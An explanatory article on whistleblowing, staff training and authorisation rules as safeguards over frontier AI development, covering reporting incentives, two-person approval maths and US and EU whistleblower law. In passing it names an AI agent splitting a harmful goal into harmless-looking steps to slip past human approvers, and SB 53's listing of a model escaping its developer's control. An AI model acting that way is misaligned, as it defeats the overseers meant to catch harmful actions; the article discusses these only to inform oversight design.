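# Whistleblowing, training and authorisation rules as safeguards for AI oversight

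## What the three safeguards are and how they depend on one another

Whistleblowing, education and authorisation rules are ways of lowering the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) through people and procedures. When outsiders cannot see a danger, a whistleblower reports it to someone who can act on it. Education teaches the people who build, watch and regulate AI systems to recognise dangers. An authorisation rule requires somebody's approval before a risky step. Banks, hospitals and armed forces have long relied on such measures. They matter for AI mainly because of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and largely decide for themselves when a model is ready, mostly out of public view.

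All three safeguards are non-technical, meaning they lower AI risk through people, rules or organisation, without changing the AI system itself. Suppose a developer fears that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. One technical safeguard is unlearning, in which engineers train the model further until it can no longer reproduce the hazardous knowledge. A non-technical safeguard is a rule that nobody may release the model until a safety committee has read the test results and approved. This rule restricts what the company may do with the model. Software often enforces such rules, for instance by locking a server until two engineers enter their credentials, but they are still non-technical because the model itself doesn't change.

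### Whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is when a person with inside knowledge reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. The European Commission's short explainer *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* describes such people as "often the first to know" about threats to the public interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds a reason whistleblowing matters in the AI industry in particular, which is that much AI development takes place out of public view.

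To make a report, somebody has to notice a problem, see that it matters and choose whom to tell. The recipient, who may be a compliance officer with no technical background, then has to judge whether the report is credible and take it to someone with the power to stop the work. Somebody should also tell the person who made the report what happened as a result, because otherwise that person cannot judge whether to escalate it.

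The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) separates three routes:

- Internal reporting stays inside the organisation. An internal channel may be a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee. Under the directive, the organisation has to acknowledge a report within seven days, put an impartial person or department in charge of it, and give the reporter feedback within three months.
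- External reporting goes to a public authority. An external channel, in the broad sense, leads to a regulator, law enforcement or a legislature; the directive's own term covers only authorities that a member state has designated to receive reports. They too have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
- Public disclosure places the information in the public domain, for example through a newspaper.

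Colleagues can check an internal report quickly and may be able to halt a release the same day, but the recipient may also be the person who caused the problem. A regulator is independent and has legal powers, but usually knows less about the model. Public disclosure can reach anyone and can't be undone, which is especially a problem when the information itself is dangerous, such as a method for getting weapons advice out of a model. The European Union therefore attaches extra conditions to public disclosure. The person must either have reported to an authority, directly or after an internal report, and seen no appropriate action in time, or have reasonable grounds to believe, for instance, that the public faces imminent danger.

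Fear of retaliation prevents many reports. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm to someone because they reported. If a report is a protected disclosure, the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Whether a report qualifies depends on the country, the subject and who receives it.

Whistleblowing here means a report made by a person. An AI model that flagged misconduct on its own would raise different questions and would fall outside the directive, which defines a "reporting person" as a natural person.

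### Education

AI literacy is the skills and knowledge a person needs to use or oversee an AI system with an understanding of its risks. These vary with the person's job. Under the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, for example, organisations should tailor AI security training to their staff's roles. At least five groups each have their own gaps in AI literacy.

Company staff may understand a model thoroughly and still not know which test results are cause for alarm or where to report them. The company's safety framework usually specifies which results are cause for alarm. It is the company's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what conditions must hold before it trains or releases a model.

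Overseers, the people assigned to watch an AI system's behaviour or output and to correct or stop it, have a different problem. Their typical failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. For example, an overseer checking an AI system's loan decisions might approve one even though a payslip in the file contradicts the system's figure for the applicant's income, because the system is usually right. This failure comes from habit as much as from a lack of knowledge, so a course on how the system works may not prevent it.

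Executives and board members can approve a release, often without having run any tests themselves, so they need to know what a test can miss. A finding of "no dangerous ability" may mean that the ability is absent, or that the testers did not find it in the three days they had.

Regulators have to judge technical reports from people they don't know. The European Union requires specific training for staff who handle whistleblower reports at public authorities, but that training covers how to handle the reports, not how to assess their technical claims. An official can keep a reporter's name confidential and meet every deadline without being able to tell whether the reporter is right about the model.

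Finally, the public needs to understand AI well enough to notice when a system has caused harm and to tell a serious disclosure from a false alarm. Otherwise, public disclosure, a whistleblower's last resort, has little effect.

### Authorisation

An authorisation rule provides that a step may not be taken until a named person or body has approved it. Developers can attach one to several points in a model's life:

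- Training. A developer cannot fully predict what a larger model will be able to do, so approval can come before the training run starts.
- Internal use. Staff often work with a new model well before customers do, and a rule that covers only release leaves this period open.
- Release to customers or the public.
- Access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls.
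- A single action by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. A user might have to approve before the agent deletes files or sends a payment.

These decisions differ greatly in pace. A board may approve a release a few times a year, with weeks to prepare, while the user of an agent may face dozens of requests in an afternoon, which makes automation bias far more likely.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to using a risk assessment to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release or use. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, all systemic risks (the large-scale risks that the most advanced models pose) must be at acceptable levels before a model is released. The chapter concerns only [a small number of companies].

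The European Commission describes them as the providers of the most advanced models.

A two-person rule is an authorisation rule that requires two people to approve a step separately. American Minuteman nuclear missile crews follow a strict version. Both officers have to agree that a launch order is valid, and each has a key. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks use a milder version, in which one employee enters a payment and a second confirms it. Either way, a careless or malicious person cannot complete the step alone, whereas an audit would find the damage only afterwards. The rule gives much less protection against an error that both people share. Two executives who have read the same faulty test report will probably both approve.

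The audit group Eticas argues in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) that missing procedures are the main cause of failure in real incidents. It says systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check them for fairness before deployment, not because the bias was impossible to fix. Eticas bases this judgement on audit experience rather than a count of cases, and it concerns discrimination more than catastrophic risk.

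### Where the safeguards stand among other measures

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of proposed measures. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, extracted 831 mitigations, defined as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, from 13 frameworks dated 2023 to 2025. They sorted the mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories, and only 101 fell into the technical and security category.

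Whistleblowing has its own subcategory. Authorisation is spread over several, with "multi-party authorization protocols" listed as an example under board oversight. Staff training has no subcategory, although crisis simulation training appears under board oversight. The team left one AI literacy programme among the 16 items that didn't fit anywhere. The examples below come partly from an online draft, the *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*.

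| Subcategory | Mitigations | Frameworks (of 13) | Relevant examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 | Anonymous channels, guarantees against retaliation |
| Board structure and oversight | 35 | 8 | Multi-party authorisation, power to veto deployment |
| Safety decision frameworks | 31 | 11 | Triggers for pausing deployment |
| Access management | 23 | 7 | Bans on high-stakes uses |
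| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 | Safety checks before wider release |
| Not classified | 16 | 8 | AI literacy programme |

The mitigation counts understate the attention given to whistleblowing. Two government documents, one American and one British, supply 373 of the 831 items, so the totals depend heavily on how finely those two divide their advice. The number of frameworks is a better guide, and by that measure whistleblowing (seven) comes close to board oversight (eight). Neither figure measures value, for which expert ratings and experiments are more direct evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier draft of the same work, warns that frequency need not reflect importance or adoption. The draft also mentions whether staff feel secure enough to speak up, a condition that lists of actions tend to miss.

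Other classifications give education more prominence. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* divides tools into technical, procedural and educational classes. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) extended the MIT taxonomy with responses to actual incidents, using a language model to classify 6,893 records from three incident databases. They added a subcategory for training and supportive measures, and found it in 10.8% to 16.5% of the records, depending on the database. That subcategory also includes new content moderators and counselling for victims, so the share for staff training alone must be lower. The records are also news reports, so a mention of training may mean only that a course was announced, not that anyone attended it.

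### How a warning fails when one safeguard is missing

Popchanovska and colleagues also draw on a theory of accidents by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which helps explain why the three safeguards need one another. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the machine, while information about what is happening travels back up. Accidents follow when a constraint is missing or nobody enforces it, or when the information is missing, wrong or late. In these terms, an authorisation rule is a constraint and a whistleblower's report is information travelling up. Education determines whether the people at either end understand the rules or reports they receive.

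Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a model in a week, and a tester finds that it can guide a beginner through an attack on the control system of a waterworks, an ability that all the earlier tests missed. If the safeguards work, the tester recognises the result as an alarm under the company's safety framework and reports it to the safety committee through an internal channel. The release waits because the committee has not yet approved it. The committee's members understand the finding, ask an outside evaluator (an independent organisation with access to the model for safety testing) to repeat the test, and hold the model back until engineers have dealt with the problem.

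Without education, the tester may note the result as a curiosity and move on to the next item. If the tester does report it, the committee may see one odd transcript beside an automated dashboard on which every score is green, and trust the dashboard. In both cases the model is released on Friday, even though the channel and the approval rule worked as designed.

Without a safe way to report, the tester who understands the danger can tell only a manager whose bonus depends on the release date. The manager promises to look into it after the launch. The tester has a mortgage and remembers what happened to the last person who complained, so says nothing more. On Thursday the committee reads the old test results and approves the release in good faith.

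Without the authorisation rule, the report can reach a competent and sympathetic compliance officer and still have no effect, because nobody has to wait for the answer. A company that met the time limits in the EU directive could acknowledge the report on the day of the release and give the tester feedback three months later. If the release included the weights, the company could not recall the copies others had downloaded by then.

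Luck can fill any of these gaps. A chief executive may hear of the finding in a corridor and stop the launch even if no rule requires it. The EU AI Office aims for something more dependable. In the code, its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous survey results showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Even then, the committee may understand the warning and release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch. The tester can then turn only to an external channel or the public, and both work better with six days left than with one.

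## Models of when people report and when an approval step helps

In the waterworks example, the tester had to weigh the chance of stopping the release against the chance of losing a job. Economists write such a choice as an inequality. A person reports when

a·V > r·L

where a is the chance that the report changes something, V is the value the person places on that change, r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss that retaliation would bring. V can be entirely unselfish. To put it on the same scale as L, one can ask how much money the person would give up to bring the change about. The numbers in the worked examples that follow are all illustrative.

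### The decision to report

Suppose the tester holds $2 million in company equity, would lose all of it on dismissal, and puts the chance of dismissal at 0.5. The expected loss, r·L, is $1 million. If stopping the release is worth $3 million to the tester, reporting makes sense only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

Equity-heavy pay is standard at frontier AI companies, and legislation does not explicitly protect that equity, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports AI industry whistleblowers. The labour-law blog OnLabor reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had about $1.7 million at stake.

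A legal remedy reduces the expected loss by less than the amount a court would award. If a court would award $600,000 and the tester would win half the time, the remedy is worth $300,000 to someone who has suffered retaliation. The expected loss becomes 0.5 × ($2,000,000 − $300,000), or $850,000, and the report still needs a 28% chance of working. If the court restored the whole $2 million half the time, the expected loss would fall to $500,000.

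Other measures affect other terms. In the table, the tester initially believes that a report has only a 10% chance of changing anything.

| Measure | Term that changes | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Does the tester report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0.3 million | $1 million | No |
| Legal remedy of $600,000, won half the time | L falls to $1.7 million | $0.3 million | $0.85 million | No |
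| Anonymous channel | r falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | Yes |
| Trusted recipient | a rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | $1.2 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Reward of $5 million if the report succeeds | V rises to $8 million | $0.8 million | $1 million | No |

The reward fails here because the tester doubts that anyone will act on a report. It would have to exceed $7 million to overcome that doubt, but no reward is needed when the recipient has a record of acting on reports.

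Anonymity can also be weaker than the table suggests. If only three people saw the test result, the company can guess who reported it, and r hardly falls. The recipient's response can also give the reporter away. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) modelled an authority that relies on reports from someone whom the wrongdoer can threaten. If the authority intervenes whenever it receives a report, the wrongdoer can infer from an intervention that someone reported. According to the abstract of a later version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, an authority that responds too readily ends up with no reports. The remedy is to make the response a less reliable sign of a report. For example, a regulator could inspect some companies at random, so that an inspection no longer proves that an employee complained.

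The two sides of the inequality also depend on each other. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models reporting in Britain's National Health Service, and assumes that managers punish a reporter only after dismissing the report. Write v for the chance that managers uphold the report, B for the reporter's benefit if they do, P for the punishment if they don't, and c for the cost of reporting at all. A person then reports when

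v·B − (1 − v)·P > c

With B at $3 million, P at $2 million and c at $100,000, the tester needs v to be above 42%. Employment protection that halved the punishment would lower this threshold to about 28%, so more people would report. But v would not change, because it depends largely on whether colleagues back the report. Ercole therefore finds that protection can increase the number of reports without increasing the rate at which managers uphold them.

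Colleagues may keep quiet even when they believe the reporter, because giving evidence exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. At an AI company, the engineer who can best confirm that the safety tests missed something may have written those tests. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, based on the leniency that competition authorities offer cartel members. Heavier liability for managers has much less effect in this model, because managers weigh the penalty by the chance that anyone discovers the report they dismissed.

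### How rewards help, and how they backfire

The economist Gary Becker treated crime as a rational choice in which people and firms break the law when they expect to gain from it. *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024), an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, applies this idea to rewards for whistleblowers. It argues that insiders will report if they gain more from reporting than from taking part, and concludes that "whistleblowing always wins", which is a stronger claim than the formal models support.

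Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, compared rewards with police officers and investigators as ways of learning about violations, and found that rewards work better when the risk of a false report is small. In a later article, summarised in *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), Givati says the size of a reward should depend on the violator's gain, the whistleblower's personal cost of reporting and the report's chance of success. A young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement, because the young employee has more future pay to lose. A true report that will probably fail also calls for a larger reward, as in the table above. In the earlier model, the best reward can rise or fall as the whistleblower's personal cost increases.

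Rewards may draw false reports because money is the one benefit that a false reporter can expect. There is no danger to stop, so V is zero without the reward. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, set out when each kind of report pays. Let R be the reward, f the penalty for a reporter whose case fails, and P the cost of retaliation. Let m be the chance that a court clears a guilty firm, and e the chance that it convicts an innocent one. For an employee who cares only about money:

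- a true report pays when (1 − m)·R − m·f > P
- a false report pays when e·R − (1 − e)·f > P

A whistleblower might face retaliation worth $1 million, plus a $500,000 penalty if the court clears the firm. If the court clears 20% of guilty firms and convicts 10% of innocent ones, any reward between about $1.4 million and $14.5 million draws true reports and no false ones. If those error rates rise to 40% and 30%, the range shrinks to between $2 million and $4.5 million.

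A stricter standard of proof protects innocent firms but clears more guilty ones. A firm loses its reason to behave well if the standard is so high that nobody reports, or so low that employees report whether or not the firm has done wrong. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that judging cases more accurately is the only change that improves matters with no drawback other than its expense. For AI, this is a reason to teach the officials who assess reports how to read a model's test results.

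Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, are less worried about false reports. They argue that compliance depends on how many reports succeed rather than how many arrive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. However, sifting tips takes time, and a warning about an imminent release needs to be reviewed quickly.

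The best policy also depends on why people report. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, left money rewards aside and compared psychological theories of motive, each of which led to a different best policy. Generally, the best policy set penalties below the maximum and pursued only some complaints, even if pursuit cost nothing. The reporting inequality suggests why motive matters. An employee who wants the danger fixed responds to a, the chance that someone acts. If the same employee is fond of the company, a ruinous fine may lower V and discourage the report. An employee with a grudge may welcome the fine, and someone who reports for money will care most about the reward.

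Large rewards have further side effects:

- Employees may stop warning their employer. Iwasaki (2025) finds that as the outside reward grows, internal reporting first becomes more likely and then falls to zero. An employee whose internal warning prevents the offence gives up the reward, as an earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, explains. Past a certain size, most will not make that sacrifice. An AI company may then lose the warning that could have stopped a release the same day.
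- Managers may share less. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which managers who fear an outside report keep defects from their staff. Reporting then falls because employees no longer know what there is to report.
- Employers may hire differently. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, model firms that choose staff partly by how unlikely they are to blow the whistle, at some cost in productivity.

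None of these models was originally developed for AI. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own. Engstrom notes in *Whither Whistleblowing* that reward schemes in practice have been limited to procurement, securities and tax fraud. A reward set as a share of a fine can be paid only if there is a fine, and an unsafe model release may not break any law.

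Beri and Baker nevertheless recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, possibly above the SEC's 30%, because those at leading developers may give up very well-paid careers. They would cap the reward at the size of the fine, since with a larger reward the whistleblower and the wrongdoer could arrange a violation together and share the profit.

### Two approvers

Like a court, an approver can make two kinds of error, letting a bad request through or refusing a good one. A two-person rule reduces the first kind, and the reduction is larger when the two people are less likely to make the same mistakes.

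Let q be the chance that one approver misses a bad request. If the approvers err independently, both miss it with probability q². If their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the probability is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The added term comes from the definition of correlation. If two approvers each err with probability q, the correlation between their errors is ρ = (P(both err) − q²) / (q(1 − q)). Rearranging gives P(both err) = q² + ρq(1 − q). When ρ is 0, the approvers err independently, and when it is 1, they miss exactly the same requests.

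| Correlation between errors | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

If two approvers each miss 20% of bad requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same bad request 12% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. When the first approver misses a bad request, the second has a 60% chance of missing it too. One better-trained approver who misses 10% would do slightly better than this pair.

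Two approvers' errors can be correlated because they rely on the same test report, have the same manager, or because one sees the other's decision first. A company can lower the correlation by giving the second approver the raw test transcripts and asking both for a verdict before either knows the other's. Choosing approvers from different departments may also help.

Requiring a second approver means more harmless requests are refused. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, either can block a step, and their errors are independent, the pair refuses nearly 10% of them.

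### Rare harms and routine approval

Most requests that reach an approver are harmless, so even a skilled approver's refusals can be mostly mistakes. If 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful, an approver who catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones will refuse 4 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones, so only 4 of about 54 refusals are correct.

To the approver, more than nine in ten refusals look like mistakes. Around 50 colleagues have had their work delayed unnecessarily, and some will complain. The 4 correct refusals bring little thanks, because the harm never happened. Someone who approved everything would be right 995 times out of 1,000, compared with about 949 for the careful approver. A company that judged its approvers by how often they were right would therefore reward routine approval.

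Accuracy is the wrong measure because the two errors do not cost the same. An approval step is worth having when

b·c·H > (1 − b)·w·D + k

where b is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the approver catches, H the cost of one harmful step, w the share of harmless requests wrongly refused, D the cost of one wrong refusal and k the cost of reviewing a request. With the numbers above, and review time left out, the step pays for itself if a harmful request costs more than about 12 times as much as a needless refusal. The release of a model that could help someone attack a waterworks clears that bar easily. An AI agent's request to delete a temporary file probably does not.

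Training enters the model mainly as a higher catch rate. If it raises c from 80% to 90%, the approver stops 4.5 harmful requests on average instead of 4. The 50 wrong refusals remain, so the pull towards routine approval is as strong as before. Training that only makes people more suspicious could strengthen that pull. An approver who catches 90% of harmful requests but wrongly refuses 15% of legitimate ones makes about 154 refusals, fewer than 5 of them right. As with the courts in the reward models, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better judgement reduces both. If training kept the catch rate at 80% and cut wrong refusals to 1%, the approver would make about 14 refusals, 4 of them right.

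Companies can also change which requests reach the approver. Suppose software clears 900 obviously safe requests and passes on 100, including all 5 harmful ones. The approver now refuses about 9 requests, nearly half of them correctly, and has ten times as long to review each one. But no person will review a harmful request that the software wrongly clears.

### What the models cannot show

The inputs to formulas like these have to be estimated separately. V is the hardest to estimate, because an observer can usually infer it only from whether the person reported, and some value of V will fit either choice. V is also a poor guide to the benefit to everyone else. A disclosure that would save a city's water supply may be worth only $3 million to the person who makes it. *Whistle Blowing*, a formal model of the US False Claims Act, identifies such a gap between private and social incentives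 to report.

People also don't seem to decide mainly by weighing their losses. James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz analysed survey answers from more than 42,000 US government employees and found that moral concerns mattered more to whistleblowing than fear of reprisal, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 26 of their 30 cases, though they drew these from lists of famous whistleblowers, which leave out people who stayed silent. The inequality can represent a moral motive as a large V, but someone who sees reporting as a duty may report even when a is close to zero. Payment might also weaken that sense of duty, but laboratory experiments conflict on this.

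The approval formulas treat error rates as fixed, but these rates can change as people adapt to the rule. A second approver may read less carefully because a first one exists. Staff learn which wording gets a request through, and an AI agent pursuing a harmful goal could split the task into steps that each look harmless. It is also unknown what share of requests are harmful in the rarest and worst ways. A company can plant fake harmful requests to measure how many its approvers catch, but only for kinds of harm somebody has already thought of.

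## What whistleblower law protects

A legal remedy makes reporting less risky only for someone the law covers. Whether it does so depends on who may report, what they may report, whom they may report to, what they must prove if their employer retaliates, and what they can then recover. Someone who falls outside the law on any of the first three points usually has no claim, however obvious the retaliation.

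No single federal statute protects all whistleblowers in private American companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* lists separate laws for railway workers and food-packing staff, among others. AI has no such law, so staff at frontier developers depend mostly on state law for protection.

### Dangers that break no law

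Most state statutes protect reports of lawbreaking, but a company may create a serious AI danger without breaking any law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose evaluators find that a new model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get round, misdescribes the test results and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then nobody can say with confidence that the release is illegal. An evaluator who warned a government agency might therefore have no remedy if the company fired them.

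The usual solution is to protect reports of danger as well. American federal employees have long been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Illinois and New York apply similar wording to private companies. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The phrase does exclude vague fears, and Bullock and Arnold accept that reports about highly speculative future harms would probably go unprotected. A test result showing what a model can do today fits the phrase much more easily than a forecast of what its successor might do.

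### California's two statutes

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) sets out in full. It applies in every industry but protects only reports of lawbreaking. Since January 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has also protected some reports of danger. The act applies to companies that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legal site FindLaw reproduces the act's whistleblower section.

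| Question | Section 1102.5 | SB 53, reports of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Any employee | Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| What may they report? | A breach of any federal, state or local law or rule | A specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom? | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
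| What must they prove? | That the report contributed to the retaliation | The same |
| What can they recover? | Lost wages, reinstatement, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Legal fees and a court order against the retaliation; lawyers disagree about damages |

Both statutes require the reporter to have reasonable cause to believe the report, so an honest mistake does not forfeit protection. Section 98.6 of the code adds a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer retaliates within 90 days of conduct protected by that section, including reports under section 1102.5.

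SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to the definitions on FindLaw, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

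The waterworks example fails this test because a model that guides a beginner through an attack on a control system is helping a human attacker, and such an attack is not one of the listed weapons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that attacks directed by a person fall outside the definition, whatever their scale. The single-incident condition also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents.

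SB 53 may do more for whistleblowers through the duties it places on companies. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Breaching any of these duties violates state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. Bullock and Arnold wrote their example before SB 53 passed, and the company in it might now break the law by misdescribing its tests. However, each developer writes its own framework, and a vague one leaves employees little to report as a breach.

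Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them.

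It is unclear what a whistleblower who wins a case would receive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered staff may seek damages for any harm. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, and expects litigation over this. The act's whistleblower section mentions only legal fees and court orders, though it preserves remedies under other laws. The $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5 will do little to deter a company with revenue in the billions.

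### The dispute over who SB 53 covers

Early drafts of SB 53 covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this coverage, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned in an analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy had both backed an early draft and regretted the narrower text. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

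Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed for limits because they feared bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. Gandhi accepted that some people would abuse wider protection. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

Lawyers can read the final wording broadly or narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. On a broad reading, anyone working on information security is responsible for addressing that risk, and the law covers a large share of the company's staff. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but says a court may have to decide, so an engineer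 may not know whether the law protects them when they have to choose whether to report.

The act lets covered employees report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk. The text therefore does not support the Public Press's further claim that the act protects most reports only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees the act covers, not what they may report. The act requires reasonable cause for belief rather than proof, though Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objects that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a flaw would cause. Even so, an employee who expects 30 deaths has to decide whether to stay silent or argue that the number would be more than 50, the act's threshold.

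### New York's existing law

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Much of its wording now follows SB 53, but it has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower section. As the Public Press reported, New York relies instead on its existing whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

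Section 740 covers current and former employees and individual contractors. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a significant danger to one person can be enough. A whistleblower may go to a supervisor or a public body, but normally must make a good-faith effort to warn the employer before going to the public body. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger. Courts can order reinstatement and back pay, and can add punitive damages for wilful retaliation.

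For a danger that breaks no law, New York's older, general statute protects a wider range of people and reports than the provision California wrote specifically for AI. But far fewer frontier AI staff work in New York, so the statute has less practical reach.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give staff across the country the same minimum protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S.1792 on 15 May 2025, with a companion bill, H.R.3460, in the House. The Senate sent S.1792 to committee that day, and as of May 2026 BillTrack50 listed no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. As of their August article, Congress had passed neither version.

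The text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

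A whistleblower could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, a member of Congress, or someone at the employer with authority to deal with the problem. Someone who suffered retaliation would file a complaint with the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days.

The bill borrows its standard of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee has to show the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, which is easier than showing it was the main reason. Suppose a manager fires a tester partly because of a report and partly because of missed deadlines. The report contributed, so the company loses unless it can show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the tester for the deadlines alone. The bill expressly applies this standard to complaints before the department but does not repeat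 it for court cases.

An employee who wins gets reinstatement, twice the back pay owed, interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force the employee into arbitration first. The waiver ban responds to agreements like those OpenAI presented to departing staff until 2024, under which they could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to learn whether theirs is enforceable.

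OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers the bill better than SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of report. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, also supports the bill but identifies several gaps.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is the most awkward. A whistleblower would have to point to both a danger and an inadequate response, but the bill does not define an appropriate one. An employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself. The burden is a little lighter than they suggest, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But an employee who reports a danger to a regulator before the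 company has had time to respond may have no protection.

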